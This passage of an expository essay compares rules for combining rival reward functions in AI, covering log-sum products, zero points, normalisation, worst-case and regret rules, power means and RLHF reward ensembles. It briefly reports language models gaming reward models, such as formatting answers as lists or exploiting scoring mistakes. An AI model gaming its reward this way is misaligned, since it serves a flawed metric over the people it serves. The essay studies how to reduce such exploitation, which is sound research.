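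That may not be very reassuring if the AI is powerful. The rule treats the candidates symmetrically, so if a score of 1 stands for the present number of happy humans and the present number of videos, it would also choose a plan that left a tenth of the happy humans and produced a hundred times as many videos. It would accept a fall from eight billion happy humans to one if the number of videos grew by a factor of more than eight billion. An AI that could fill galaxies with videos might well be able to produce such an increase.

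The first example avoided this problem because the AI could choose any split. From the even split, it can at most double the videos, from 0.5 to 1, and doing so would leave no happy humans, so no trade of this kind is attractive. The problem arises when the AI has few options, or when the plan that greatly expands one candidate also badly damages the other. The logarithm then limits the damage only in proportion to the available gains.

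### Zero as a veto

As R1 approaches zero, log(R1) falls without limit, so no finite score on R2 can make up for R1 = 0. The same is true for every candidate on the list. If the AI has an option that leaves all the scores above zero, it will prefer that option to any outcome in which a score is zero.

The log-sum rule treats every candidate as necessary, which suits some values much better than others. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong instead sorts the variables people might care about into three kinds and builds a separate formula for each. Some are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount. Some, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary. Others, such as suffering, are disastrous if they go too far in the wrong direction. The necessary variables multiply the total value of the first kind by one if they are present and by zero if they are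 absent.

In the happy-humans case, the video goal gets a veto as well. A world with billions of happy people and no videos has R2 = 0, so the rule ranks it below a world with one happy person and one video. Satisfying this veto takes few resources if the AI can easily make a few videos. But a list of a thousand candidates contains a thousand vetoes, some of them from badly mistaken extrapolations, and satisfying all of them at once may take a lot of resources or be impossible.

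The veto is also strangely abrupt. In the example of the eight billion people, the rule allows trading all but one of them for enough videos, but no number of videos can make up for losing the last. Most people would probably object well before that point.

Risk makes matters worse, because if the AI averages the logarithms of the possible outcomes' scores, any chance of a zero score, however small, gives the whole plan a score of minus infinity. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then ties with a plan that makes extinction certain. Taking the logarithm of the expected scores instead, as in the notation Ri(π), avoids the infinity but creates a separate difficulty with lotteries.

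One could also write the rule as a product. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* prefers this form for a related rule, which averages a single utility over uncertain outcomes by multiplication, partly because a product can include a zero, whereas the logarithm of zero is undefined. But the product is still zero whenever any candidate's score is zero. If extinction is unavoidable for one candidate, every option scores zero, and the AI has no reason to consider the other candidates. Adding a small constant inside each logarithm would let the rule rank these outcomes again, but it moves the zero point and can change the AI's choice in all other cases.

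### What the even split depends on

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so all the scores have to be positive. Multiplying negative scores is possible, but gives perverse results. An outcome that scores −5 on both candidates has a product of 25, so it would beat an outcome that scores 1 on both.

The resources also have to be divisible. An AI that must choose one of two designs for a whole society can't build half of each, and its choice may more closely resemble the one between A and B above.

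Returns on the resources must not grow too fast either. Suppose each tenth of the resources doubles the number of happy humans if the AI spends it on them, and triples the number of videos if the AI spends it on those. This could happen if both kinds of production feed on themselves. The scores are

R1 = 2^(10x)

R2 = 3^(10(1 − x))

The logarithm of an exponentially growing score grows linearly, so the rule no longer splits spending between humans and videos. Spending everything on videos makes the product of the scores 59,049, compared with 7,776 for an even split and 1,024 for spending everything on humans. The log-sum rule therefore chooses the videos, and the number of happy humans stays at its starting level.

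Finally, pursuing one candidate must not do too much damage to the others. Armstrong shows why with a version of his robot example that has two extra squares, each giving 0.7 to one candidate and 0.5 to the other. A robot that is 50.1 percent confident in the left candidate goes to the square where that candidate gets 0.7, because the average reward there is about 0.60 a turn, compared with 0.50 on the left candidate's own square. Even a plain weighted average produces a compromise here, because the extra squares reward both candidates well.

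In the other version, each extra square gives one candidate 1.5 and takes 0.1 from the other. Under the plain average, the robot goes to the square that favours the left candidate, and the right candidate loses 0.1 every turn. If the robot applied the log-sum rule to the totals over a long period, and walking carried no penalty, it would divide its time equally between the two extra squares, and each candidate would get 0.7 a turn on average. This works because a later gain of 1.5 makes up for an earlier loss of 0.1. Later gains can't make up for many of the losses people care about, such as deaths.

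A last variation on the resource example shows how much damage the rule can absorb. Let each unit spent on one candidate also destroy k units of the other's score, so that

R1 = x − k(1 − x)

R2 = (1 − x) − k·x

An even split gives each candidate a score of (1 − k)/2, which is a quarter when k = 0.5 and zero when k = 1. No other split leaves both scores above zero when k = 1, so the rule offers no guidance when k is 1 or more. Armstrong's example of antagonistic candidates pairs a goal of keeping people happy with negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. On that view, the best world may be one with nobody in it. He considers such conflicts much more dangerous than ordinary competition for resources, especially if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

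### Logarithms of probabilities

A sum of logarithms can also be derived from probability, without assuming diminishing returns. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, where they wanted to train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. For each criterion, developers commonly train a separate reward model, a program that learns from human judgements to score the language model's answers. They then train the language model on a weighted sum of the scores, which lets a high score for helpfulness offset a low score for harmlessness.

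Wang and colleagues began by stating what the training should achieve. Let π0(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and let p(good | y) be the probability that y counts as good. They wanted a new model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π0(y) × p(good | y)

This is the original model with its answers filtered for quality. Standard training maximises a score u(y) with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and if the penalty has a weight of one, the ideal result is proportional to

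π0(y) × e^u(y)

The two expressions match if u(y) = log p(good | y). The logarithm thus follows from the goal and the training method.

They still needed the probability that an answer is good. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, of which a person has picked the better one. If r(y) is the reward model's score, the standard assumption is that people prefer y to another answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The score to maximise is then

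u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(reference))

This is the log-sigmoid transformation. Well below the reference, it rises almost one for one with the original score. Above the reference it soon flattens out:

| Original score relative to the reference | Gain in the transformed score |
|---|---|
| From −5 to −4 | 0.99 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.38 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers, one that people would prefer to the reference 99 percent of the time and another that they would prefer 99.9 percent of the time. Few people would notice the difference. Yet training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so much of the tenfold shift would come from noise.

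When there are several criteria, the method adds the transformed scores. If the judgements of an answer on each criterion are independent, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of that product. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each of two criteria, while another beats it 45 percent of the time on the first and 99 percent on the second. The original scores add up to the same total for both answers. But the probability of being good on both criteria is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, so the transformed sum favours the first, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both.

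This is the log-sum rule with probabilities as the candidates' scores, which makes it more cautious. A probability can't exceed 1, so option A, with its score of 100, can't arise. If one candidate's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the other's must rise tenfold to make up for it, which is possible only if it starts at 0.1 or lower.

The probabilistic reading fits rival extrapolations less well than it fits helpfulness and harmlessness. People want an answer to be both helpful and harmless, but they don't want both happy humans and endless videos. If only one candidate is correct, the probability that an outcome is good is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, and there is no reason to multiply them. The product is the chance that the outcome is good by every candidate's standard. An AI that doesn't know which candidate is correct might reasonably aim for that out of caution,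 but its uncertainty alone doesn't require it.

Independence is also doubtful when candidates are near-duplicates. Suppose 99 variants of the video goal nearly always agree, and each has a 50 percent chance of rating an outcome as good. The chance that all of them do so is then also close to 50 percent. Multiplying the 99 probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1.6 in 10^30, because it counts one judgement 99 times, as in the duplicate problem.

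### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a very small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters on human comparisons published by Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 answers to each question from the original model and set the reference at about the 85th percentile of their scores.

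On each criterion separately, training on the transformed scores beat training on the untransformed ones at every distance from the original model. This held whether the answers were judged by a larger reward model or by a language model that compared pairs of answers. The transformed scores led to fewer very poor answers and fewer suspiciously high-scoring ones. They also reduced the models' use of two shortcuts they had learned for getting high reward, writing answers as lists and telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

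For both criteria together, the researchers compared the transformed sum with the best of nine plain weighted sums. An answer won if it beat the original model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won clearly more often, both after reinforcement learning and when the researchers drew up to 191 answers from the unchanged model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Drawing answers from an unchanged model gives little room to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain in that setting to the transformed sum requiring answers to meet both criteria. The gap grew much wider after heavy training, because the model trained on the plain sum also exploited the reward models' mistakes.

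This is decent evidence that a sum of logarithms produces more balanced answers than a sum of raw scores. But success was defined as doing well on both criteria, which is what the transformed sum was designed to achieve. The evidence that people would prefer the results overall is weaker. The results also depended heavily on the choice of reference. In a test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero performed worse than the original scores, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid brought no improvement. For the combined tests, the researchers chose new reference levels partly by looking at which weights had worked best for the plain sum, and they say these choices were probably not optimal.

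Researchers who train language models returned to the problem in 2026 with an idea from economics, the Inada conditions. These require the value of an extra unit to grow without limit as the amount approaches zero, and to shrink towards zero as the amount becomes very large. The researchers describe how averaging rewards leads to undesirable text, and propose a transformation, inspired by these conditions, that is more sensitive to low rewards and less sensitive to high ones. The plain logarithm of a positive score meets both conditions. The log-sigmoid of a reward model's score meets only the second, because its slope never exceeds one, so training on it puts a limited penalty on making a terrible answer slightly worse.

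## Units and zero points

The zero point and unit of a reward function are arbitrary, so its numbers carry less information than they appear to. *Zero utils why utility wants to be additive* gives the example of someone assigning numbers to green tea, black tea and no drink. They can choose two of the numbers freely, such as 0 for no drink and 1 for black tea. The third then depends on which gambles they would take. If they would swap a certain black tea for a gamble between green tea and no drink once the chance of green tea reaches one half, green tea is worth 2. If they had started with 10 for no drink and 15 for black tea, green tea would be worth 20 and their choices would be exactly the same.

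An agent that maximises expected reward generally behaves the same way under R as under a·R + b, for any positive a and any b. The factor a sets the unit and b moves the zero. Neither matters when the agent has only one reward function, but both can matter once it has two. Economists know this problem from comparing utilities between people. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, but their separate utility functions don't show whose preference is stronger. Armstrong makes the same point in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* about a single agent that is unsure of its own goal.

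Suppose an AI has two plans. R1 counts happy people in billions and R2 counts videos in trillions.

| Plan | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 100 |
| Q | 1 | 200 |

The plain sum favours Q by 201 to 110. If R1's count of people were in millions, the plain sum would favour P by 10,100 to 1,200. The log-sum rule, which ranks plans by the product of their scores, favours P by five to one in either unit.

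Now suppose 100 trillion of the videos already exist and R2 counts only new ones. Both plans lose 100 points on R2, so the plain sum still favours Q by the same margin. But P's product falls to zero while Q's is 100, so the log-sum rule switches to Q.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | What it looks at | Common units? | Meaningful zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Total of the scores | Yes | No |
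| Log-sum | Product of the scores | No | Yes |
| Worst-case | Lowest score | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute regret | Largest shortfall from a candidate's best attainable score | Yes | No |
| Ratio to the best | Lowest score as a share of the best attainable score | No | Yes |

Regret is a difference, so adding a constant to a candidate's values doesn't change it, and a share is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the unit. The worst-case rule compares one candidate's raw number directly with another's, so changing the unit or zero point of either can change which is lower.

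The log-sum rule therefore avoids the problem of choosing units, but not the problem of choosing zero points. Avoiding the first is worthwhile because there is no agreed rate of exchange between happy humans and videos. But designers who adopt the rule for this reason have to be much more careful about where each candidate's zero lies.

### Moving the zero

When an AI divides one unit of resources between humans and videos, the log-sum rule gives half to each. That result assumed that there would be no happy humans if the AI spent nothing on them. Let c be the happiness that exists already, as a fraction of what the AI's whole budget could add. If x is the share that the AI spends on humans, then

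R1 = x + c

R2 = 1 − x

The slope of log(R1) + log(R2) is 1/(x + c) − 1/(1 − x). It is zero when 1 − x = x + c, so the best share is x = (1 − c)/2.

| Existing happiness, c | Share spent on humans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

By R1's standard, the AI's options are the same in all these rows, because each extra unit of spending adds the same amount of happiness. The result could be defended on the grounds that happiness has diminishing returns, so people who already have plenty need less, but only if c measures how well off the people are whom the AI could help. c might also include the happiness of people the AI can't affect, such as the dead or people in a distant galaxy. Counting their happiness would move resources from living humans to videos.

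Existing videos have the opposite effect. If d units of them already exist, the best share for humans is (1 − c + d)/2, so whether humans get more or less than half depends on which inventory is larger.

In this example, a badly placed zero does less damage as the AI's resources grow and it can add more happiness relative to what already exists. An AI that could add a hundred times the existing happiness has c = 0.01 and spends 49.5 percent on humans. An AI that could only double the existing happiness has c = 1 and spends nothing on them.

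A designer can also set the zero too high. Suppose R1 counts only happiness above a certain standard, and reaching that standard takes half the resources. Then c = −0.5 and humans get three quarters of the resources. Raising a candidate's zero thus increases its share, up to a point. If the video goal also needed half the resources to reach zero, no division would bring both scores above zero.

The zero also sets the level at which a candidate can veto a plan. If R1's zero is a world without happy people, the log-sum rule may trade away nearly all happy people for enough videos. If the zero is seven billion happy people, the rule will reject any plan that leaves seven billion or fewer, provided some other plan keeps every score positive. This could make the rule much safer, but the designer would need to know the lowest acceptable level for every candidate.

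### Scores below zero

Some candidates have no positive scores. If a candidate's score for a world is −s, where s is the amount of suffering in it, a world without suffering scores zero and every other world scores less, so the logarithm is undefined for all of them. The obvious repair is to add a constant K, larger than the worst suffering that could occur, and use log(K − s).

The size of K then determines how much moderate suffering matters. With K = 2, a rise in s from 0 to 1 lowers the combined goal by 0.69, as much as halving the score on another candidate would. With K = 1,000, the same rise lowers it by 0.001. An AI that could cause enormous suffering needs a large K, which gives almost no weight to suffering on the present scale. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) avoid adding a constant by joining an exponential for losses to a logarithm for gains, though the result still depends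 on where losses begin.

### Three ways to normalise

The plain sum needs common units, because without them a single candidate with extreme values can dominate the total. Armstrong's example in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* is a moral theory he calls exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies a population's average happiness by two to the power of the population's size. For ten thousand people that factor has more than 3,000 digits, so almost any probability above zero is enough for this theory to determine what the AI does.

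Normalisation takes the units from the candidates' own scores over a set of options. To see how, add two further plans to P and Q:

| Plan | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 100 |
| Q | 1 | 200 |
| S | 1 | 100 |
| T | 0 | 200 |

Q is at least as good as S and T on both candidates, so the choice is still between P and Q. After rescaling, the AI adds the two scores.

1. *By range.* Subtract each candidate's lowest score and divide by the gap between its highest and lowest. The gap is 10 for R1 and 100 for R2. P gets 1 + 0 = 1, and Q gets 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.
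2. *By variance.* Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average. R1 has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.06, and R2 has 150 and 50. P gets 7/4.06 − 50/50, which is about 0.72. Q gets −2/4.06 + 50/50, about 0.51.
3. *By the best attainable score.* Divide by the highest score. P gets 10/10 + 100/200 = 1.5, and Q gets 1/10 + 200/200 = 1.1.

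Range normalisation selects Q, and the other two methods select P. The third result holds only if R2 counts the existing videos. If it counts only new ones, P gets 1 and Q gets 1.1, because dividing by the best score removes the unit but does not move the zero point. In economics, *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) works out the properties of rules that divide each person's score by the best that person could obtain as a dictator.

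Range and variance normalisation give different results here because R2 sorts the plans into two equal groups, while under R1 one plan is very good and three are poor. Range normalisation uses only the highest and lowest values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this gives far too much influence to goals that sort everything into two groups. They describe Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 percent to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

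Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second view as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the first. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, that difference equals the value of 20 billion happy lives, and saving a family of four is one five-billionth of it. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second view were only one in a hundred million.

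Variance normalisation gives less weight to such two-group goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue for it from the principle that equally probable goals should have equal say. A goal that scores all options the same has no influence on any decision, so they measure a goal's say by its distance from the nearest goal of that kind. If the scores are treated as coordinates, the ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other distance measures lead to other methods, including range, and they concede that the straight-line measure isn't obviously right. Their second argument is based on how much a little extra confidence in a goal would improve decisions by that goal's own standard. Under their assumptions, only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for all goals.

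### Options that nobody would choose

S and T are worse than Q, but they helped decide the choice between P and Q. With only P and Q available, each candidate would give one plan its best score and the other its worst, and normalising by range or by variance would produce a tie. The result can change again if we add a fifth plan, U, which deletes every video and leaves one billion happy people. U is worse than P according to both candidates, but it extends R2's range from 100 to 200. Under range normalisation, P then rises from 1 to 1.5 while Q stays at 1.1, so adding an option that neither candidate recommends makes the AI switch from Q to P.

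Under variance normalisation, duplicating an option can change which option wins. Adding a second version of P to the four plans, identical except for the colour of its ink, raises R1's standard deviation to about 4.59 and lowers R2's to about 49. P then gets 0.40 and Q gets 0.48, so listing P twice makes it lose. Range normalisation ignores the copy because the highest and lowest scores stay the same. Partly for this reason, Armstrong concludes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents work he did with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, that the crude range method has the best formal properties. He also notes that no normalisation can be immune to irrelevant options unless it ignores unanimous improvements or lets one candidate dictate the result.

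A reader of that essay proposed fixing the units by an everyday resource, so that an extra dollar is worth the same according to every candidate. This avoids any reference to remote catastrophes. The reader then found a flaw that is serious for candidates with logarithmic returns. When the AI spends less on such a candidate, the next dollar does more good by that candidate's standard. Keeping the dollar's value equal across candidates therefore means cutting this candidate's weight. The AI then spends even less on it, and so on until it spends nothing.

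Another way to reduce the influence of stray options is to set the scale once, over all the decisions that the AI might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this broad approach to normalising afresh within each decision, partly because the narrow approach can send an agent round in circles. Take three options and three candidates with these weights and rankings:

| Weight | Ranking, best first |
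|---|---|
| 0.4 | Z, Y, X |
| 0.3 | X, Z, Y |
| 0.3 | Y, X, Z |

In a choice between two options, narrow normalisation gives the option each candidate ranks higher the same lead, so the decision becomes a weighted vote. These votes form a cycle, in which Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. Narrow normalisation also prevents a decision from being trivial under one candidate and momentous under another.

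The broad approach needs a probability for every decision that the AI might face, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls on such a scale. New information also causes problems, as a reader of Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* pointed out. Suppose an AI is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and thinks it equally likely that the universe can support some number of people or a million times that number. It sets the units of each goal by that goal's expected range. If the universe then turns out to be small, the total view has about 1/500,000 of the average view's influence. If the universe is large, it has about twice as much influence as the average view. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but that gives the total view less weight in large universes and more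 in small ones, and he left the question open.

### Where to put the zero

A normalisation usually compares full control by a candidate with some alternative. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong describes this as the price that a supporter of the candidate would pay to take control. In range normalisation, the alternative is control by an enemy who wants the worst for that candidate. In other methods, it is a random choice or a default outcome. Any of these alternatives can also serve as the zero point for the log-sum rule, and each builds in a judgement about what people are entitled to expect.

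The status quo is the easiest zero point to measure. If there are eight billion happy people and 100 trillion videos today, P scores 2 and 0 relative to the present, and Q scores −7 and 100. Neither plan scores above zero on both. This choice of zero gives every candidate a veto over any loss from its present position, whether or not that position is defensible. For instance, if one candidate values cheap meat, the rule will reject a plan that ends factory farming and raises the price of meat, as long as some plan scores above zero on every candidate.

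Inaction, meaning whatever would happen if the AI did nothing, adjusts better to a changing world. If a disease would otherwise kill seven billion people, saving three billion of them counts as a gain. Bargaining theory uses a similar baseline, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. But what counts as "doing nothing" can be arbitrary. An AI flying an aeroplane would crash it by doing nothing, so almost any flight would count as a gain over that baseline.

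Armstrong long favoured the random choice as a baseline, but *Best utility normalisation method to date?* explains that it changes with how one counts the options and includes policies that no candidate would recommend. He proposed instead to pick a candidate at random, according to its probability, and follow its best policy. This fails as a zero point for the log-sum rule in the simplest resource example. A coin toss between all humans and all videos gives an expected score of one half on each, and no division of the resources beats that on both.

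Armstrong used this method to set the units for a weighted sum, where it counts probability twice. Suppose R1 = x has a probability of 90 percent and R2 = 1 − x has 10 percent. The random pick gives R1 an expected 0.9, which is 0.1 short of its best, so the method multiplies R1 by ten. R2 is 0.9 short, so it barely changes. When the sum applies the probabilities again, R1 outweighs R2 by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

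If zero is set at the worst feasible outcome, no score can be negative. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, measured people's utilities from such a point before multiplying them. They called it the origin and defined it as one of the worst states for everyone. Rival goals for an AI may have no worst state in common, so each might need its own zero point. A powerful AI could also bring about outcomes far worse than any it is seriously considering, so zero would be far below the scores of the options under consideration.

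Suppose the worst outcome lies 100 units below the point where the AI spends nothing on a candidate, so that R1 = 100 + x and R2 = 100 + (1 − x). An even split gives a product of 10,100.25, and spending everything on videos gives 10,100. The even split still scores higher, but the margin is so small that a modest advantage for videos would overturn it. If a unit of resources adds two points to R2 instead of one, the product is 10,150.5 for the even split and 10,200 for spending everything on videos. This far from zero, the logarithm is nearly a straight line, so the log-sum rule behaves almost exactly like a plain sum.

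## Worst-case rules and the range between minimum and average

The worst-case rule ignores every candidate except the one that does worst. It chooses the policy π with the highest value of

min(R1(π), R2(π), …, Rn(π))

Minimax regret also judges a policy only by its worst-off candidate, but it measures each candidate's shortfall from the best score it could have had. If Ri* is the best score that any policy attains on Ri, the regret of π on Ri is Ri* − Ri(π), and the rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which deals with reward functions that people have only partly specified, presents this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the candidate on which that policy has the most regret. Whichever candidate on the list is correct, the policy will fall short of the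 best possible score by no more than its largest regret. The definition can also cover uncertainty about facts. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), the rival models may differ in what is rewarded, what the agent's actions lead to and where it starts.

### Two rules, opposite answers

Take the AI that divides one unit of resources between happy humans and videos, with R1 = x and R2 = 1000(1 − x). The lower of the two scores is highest when they are equal, so the worst-case rule sets

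x = 1000(1 − x)

which gives x = 1000/1001, or about 0.999. The best attainable scores are 1 and 1000, so the regrets are 1 − x on R1 and 1000x on R2. The larger regret is smallest when 1 − x = 1000x, which gives x = 1/1001, or about 0.001.

| Rule | Share to humans | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Minimax regret | 0.001 | 0.001 | 999 |
| Either rule, after dividing each candidate by its best score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
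| Log-sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |

Both rules guard against the worst case, but they disagree about how to use nearly everything the AI owns. The worst-case rule favours the candidate that is hardest to satisfy, which here is R1, while minimax regret favours the candidate with the most to lose. If the AI became ten times better at making videos, the worst-case rule would cut the videos' share to a tenth of its previous size, and minimax regret would cut the humans' share by the same factor. So telling the AI to be cautious between candidates doesn't determine what it does. The designer also has to specify what counts as a bad result for a candidate, and in which units. Normalising removes the disagreement in this example, but it again raises the question of which normalisation to use.

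The two rules also respond differently to options that nobody takes. Suppose an AI has these plans:

| Plan | R1 | R2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 6 |

With only A and B available, minimax regret selects A. If C becomes possible, the best attainable R2 rises from 6 to 9. A falls five points short of that, so the rule switches to B. C might be a universe of videos with no people in it. The AI doesn't choose C, but its ability to bring C about halves the humans' score. The worst-case rule selects A whether or not C is possible.

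### What the minimum gives up

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that the minimum contains no information about trade-offs. He imagines a trillion trillion things that might each be necessary for a good world, of which only one is. The minimum treats all of them as necessary and allows no risk to any, whereas a weighted total would allow a small risk to one of them in exchange for a large enough gain.

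The worst-case rule also accepts any loss on other scores for a tiny improvement in the lowest one. If one plan scores (1000, 0.001) on R1 and R2 and another scores (1, 0.002), the rule prefers the second, giving up 999 points on R1 to gain 0.001 on R2. It would still prefer the second if the first scored a billion on R1. The log-sum rule prefers the first plan because its scores multiply to 1, while the second plan's multiply to 0.002.

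A reader of the essay described a case where planning for the worst seems right. A vehicle has to cross a minefield, and an opponent has placed the mines where they would do the most harm. If the driver can't predict the opponent's choices directly, the sensible route is the one that does best against the worst placement. The case for the minimum is weaker for human values, because nobody chooses the correct statement of them in order to trap an AI. But a powerful search for high scores tends to find the outcomes where a candidate statement is most wrong, and such a search may be similar enough to an opponent to justify some of the same caution.

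Armstrong also admitted that his comparison was a little unfair. He had carefully designed his functions for averaging and then taken their minimum, when he could have designed functions better suited to the minimum. He also accepted that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case the cruder rule of taking the minimum could be safer in practice. Overall, he still favoured the weighted total.

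### Power means

There are many rules between the plain average and the minimum. One family raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and undoes the power:

Mp = ((R1^p + R2^p)/2)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity only the lowest score matters. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, but its limit exists. For p close to zero, R^p is approximately 1 + p·log(R), so the average inside the brackets is approximately

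1 + p·(log(R1) + log(R2))/2

In the limit, raising this to the power 1/p gives the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the square root of R1 × R2. Maximising this square root is the same as maximising the product, so the log-sum rule is the power mean with exponent zero.

In the resource example, setting the slope to zero shows that, for any p below 1, spending on humans divided by spending on videos equals 1000^(p/(p − 1)).

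| Exponent p | Share to humans |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 |
| 1/4 | 0.09 |
| 0 (log-sum) | 0.5 |
| −1/2 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0.97 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.999 |

The factor of 1000 drops out only when the exponent is zero. With a positive exponent, the candidate that is easy to satisfy gets more than half, and with a negative exponent the other one does. Minimax regret happens to give the same split as an exponent of one half, which is less cautious than the log-sum rule.

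Exponents below zero have one large advantage, which is that they limit how much of one value the AI will give up for another. The log-sum rule would let the number of happy humans fall from eight billion to one if the number of videos grew by a large enough factor. With an exponent of −1, the AI instead minimises 1/R1 + 1/R2, where R1 and R2 are the numbers of happy humans and videos relative to today's. The sum starts at 2. However many videos the AI makes, 1/R2 can't fall below zero, so a plan that pushes 1/R1 above 2 can never be an improvement. The AI will therefore not let the number of happy humans fall below four billion, half the present number.

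That limit depends on the units. If the present stock of videos counted as 0.001 instead of 1, the sum would start at 1001, and the AI could accept a fall to about eight million happy humans. If it counted as 1000, the limit would be 99.9 percent of the present number of happy humans. A designer who wants this protection has to give up the log-sum rule's independence from units. Like the logarithm, the negative powers need positive scores.

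### The exponential family

Another family accepts scores of any sign. It replaces the candidates' scores on a plan with

−β log E[exp(−R/β)]

where E is the average over candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and β is a positive number that the designer sets. A large β gives nearly the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives nearly the minimum.

To see what happens in between, write μ for the weighted average of the scores and σ² for their variance, the average squared distance from μ. When β is large, R/β is small, and expanding the exponential to second order gives

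E[exp(−R/β)] ≈ 1 − μ/β + E[R²]/(2β²)

The logarithm of 1 + u is approximately u − u²/2. Applying this and keeping terms up to 1/β² gives

log E[exp(−R/β)] ≈ −μ/β + (E[R²] − μ²)/(2β²)

The bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −β leaves

μ − σ²/(2β)

To a first approximation, the rule takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the candidates. Suppose a plan scores 5 on R1 and −3 on R2, with equal weights. The average is 1 and the variance is 16.

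| β | Exact value | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −2.31 | −7 |
| 0.1 | −2.93 | −79 |

If the alternative is to do nothing and score zero on both, an AI with β = 10 goes ahead with the plan, and one with β = 1 does not.

The approximation fails badly at the bottom of the table, where it falls far below −3, the lowest score that either candidate gives. It can also make the AI prefer a plan that is worse for everyone. With β = 1, lowering the first score from 5 to 0 raises the approximate value from −7 to about −2.6, because the candidates disagree less. The exact formula doesn't have this fault, and its value falls from −2.31 to −2.36.

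In the exact formula, probability affects how much protection a candidate gets, which is what Armstrong found missing from the minimum. If Ri has probability p, the combined value can never exceed

Ri + β log(1/p)

however well the plan does on all the other candidates. For a candidate with probability one half, the ceiling is 0.69β above its own score. For a candidate with a probability of one in a million it is 13.8β above, so an unlikely candidate has to do very badly before it blocks a plan.

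β has the same units as the rewards, so the family needs a common scale. It needs meaningful zero points as well, because adding 0.69β to all of R1's scores has the same effect as halving R1's weight relative to the others. In the resource example with equal weights, humans get 99 percent of the resources at β = 1 and 31 percent at β = 100. They get nothing once β exceeds about 145, whereas the log-sum rule always leaves them a share.

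The two families are closely related, because applying the exponential formula to log(R) instead of R gives the logarithm of a power mean with exponent −1/β. As β grows without limit, this version approaches the log-sum rule.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) combined the two shapes in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. They used log(x + 1) for a score x above zero and 1 − exp(−x) for a score below it, then added the results. The plan that scores 5 and −3 gets about 1.8 − 19.1, so the loss outweighs the gain. They preferred a smooth curve to a rule that first brings every objective up to a threshold, partly because designers may not know where to set the threshold. They also thought that a strict minimum could become too inflexible with dozens of objectives.

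### One formula for several rules in language-model training

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the exponential formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward model's scores. To guard against answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes, researchers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers that the models score differently. Researchers had been combining the scores by taking their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of their variance, with little theory to help them choose.

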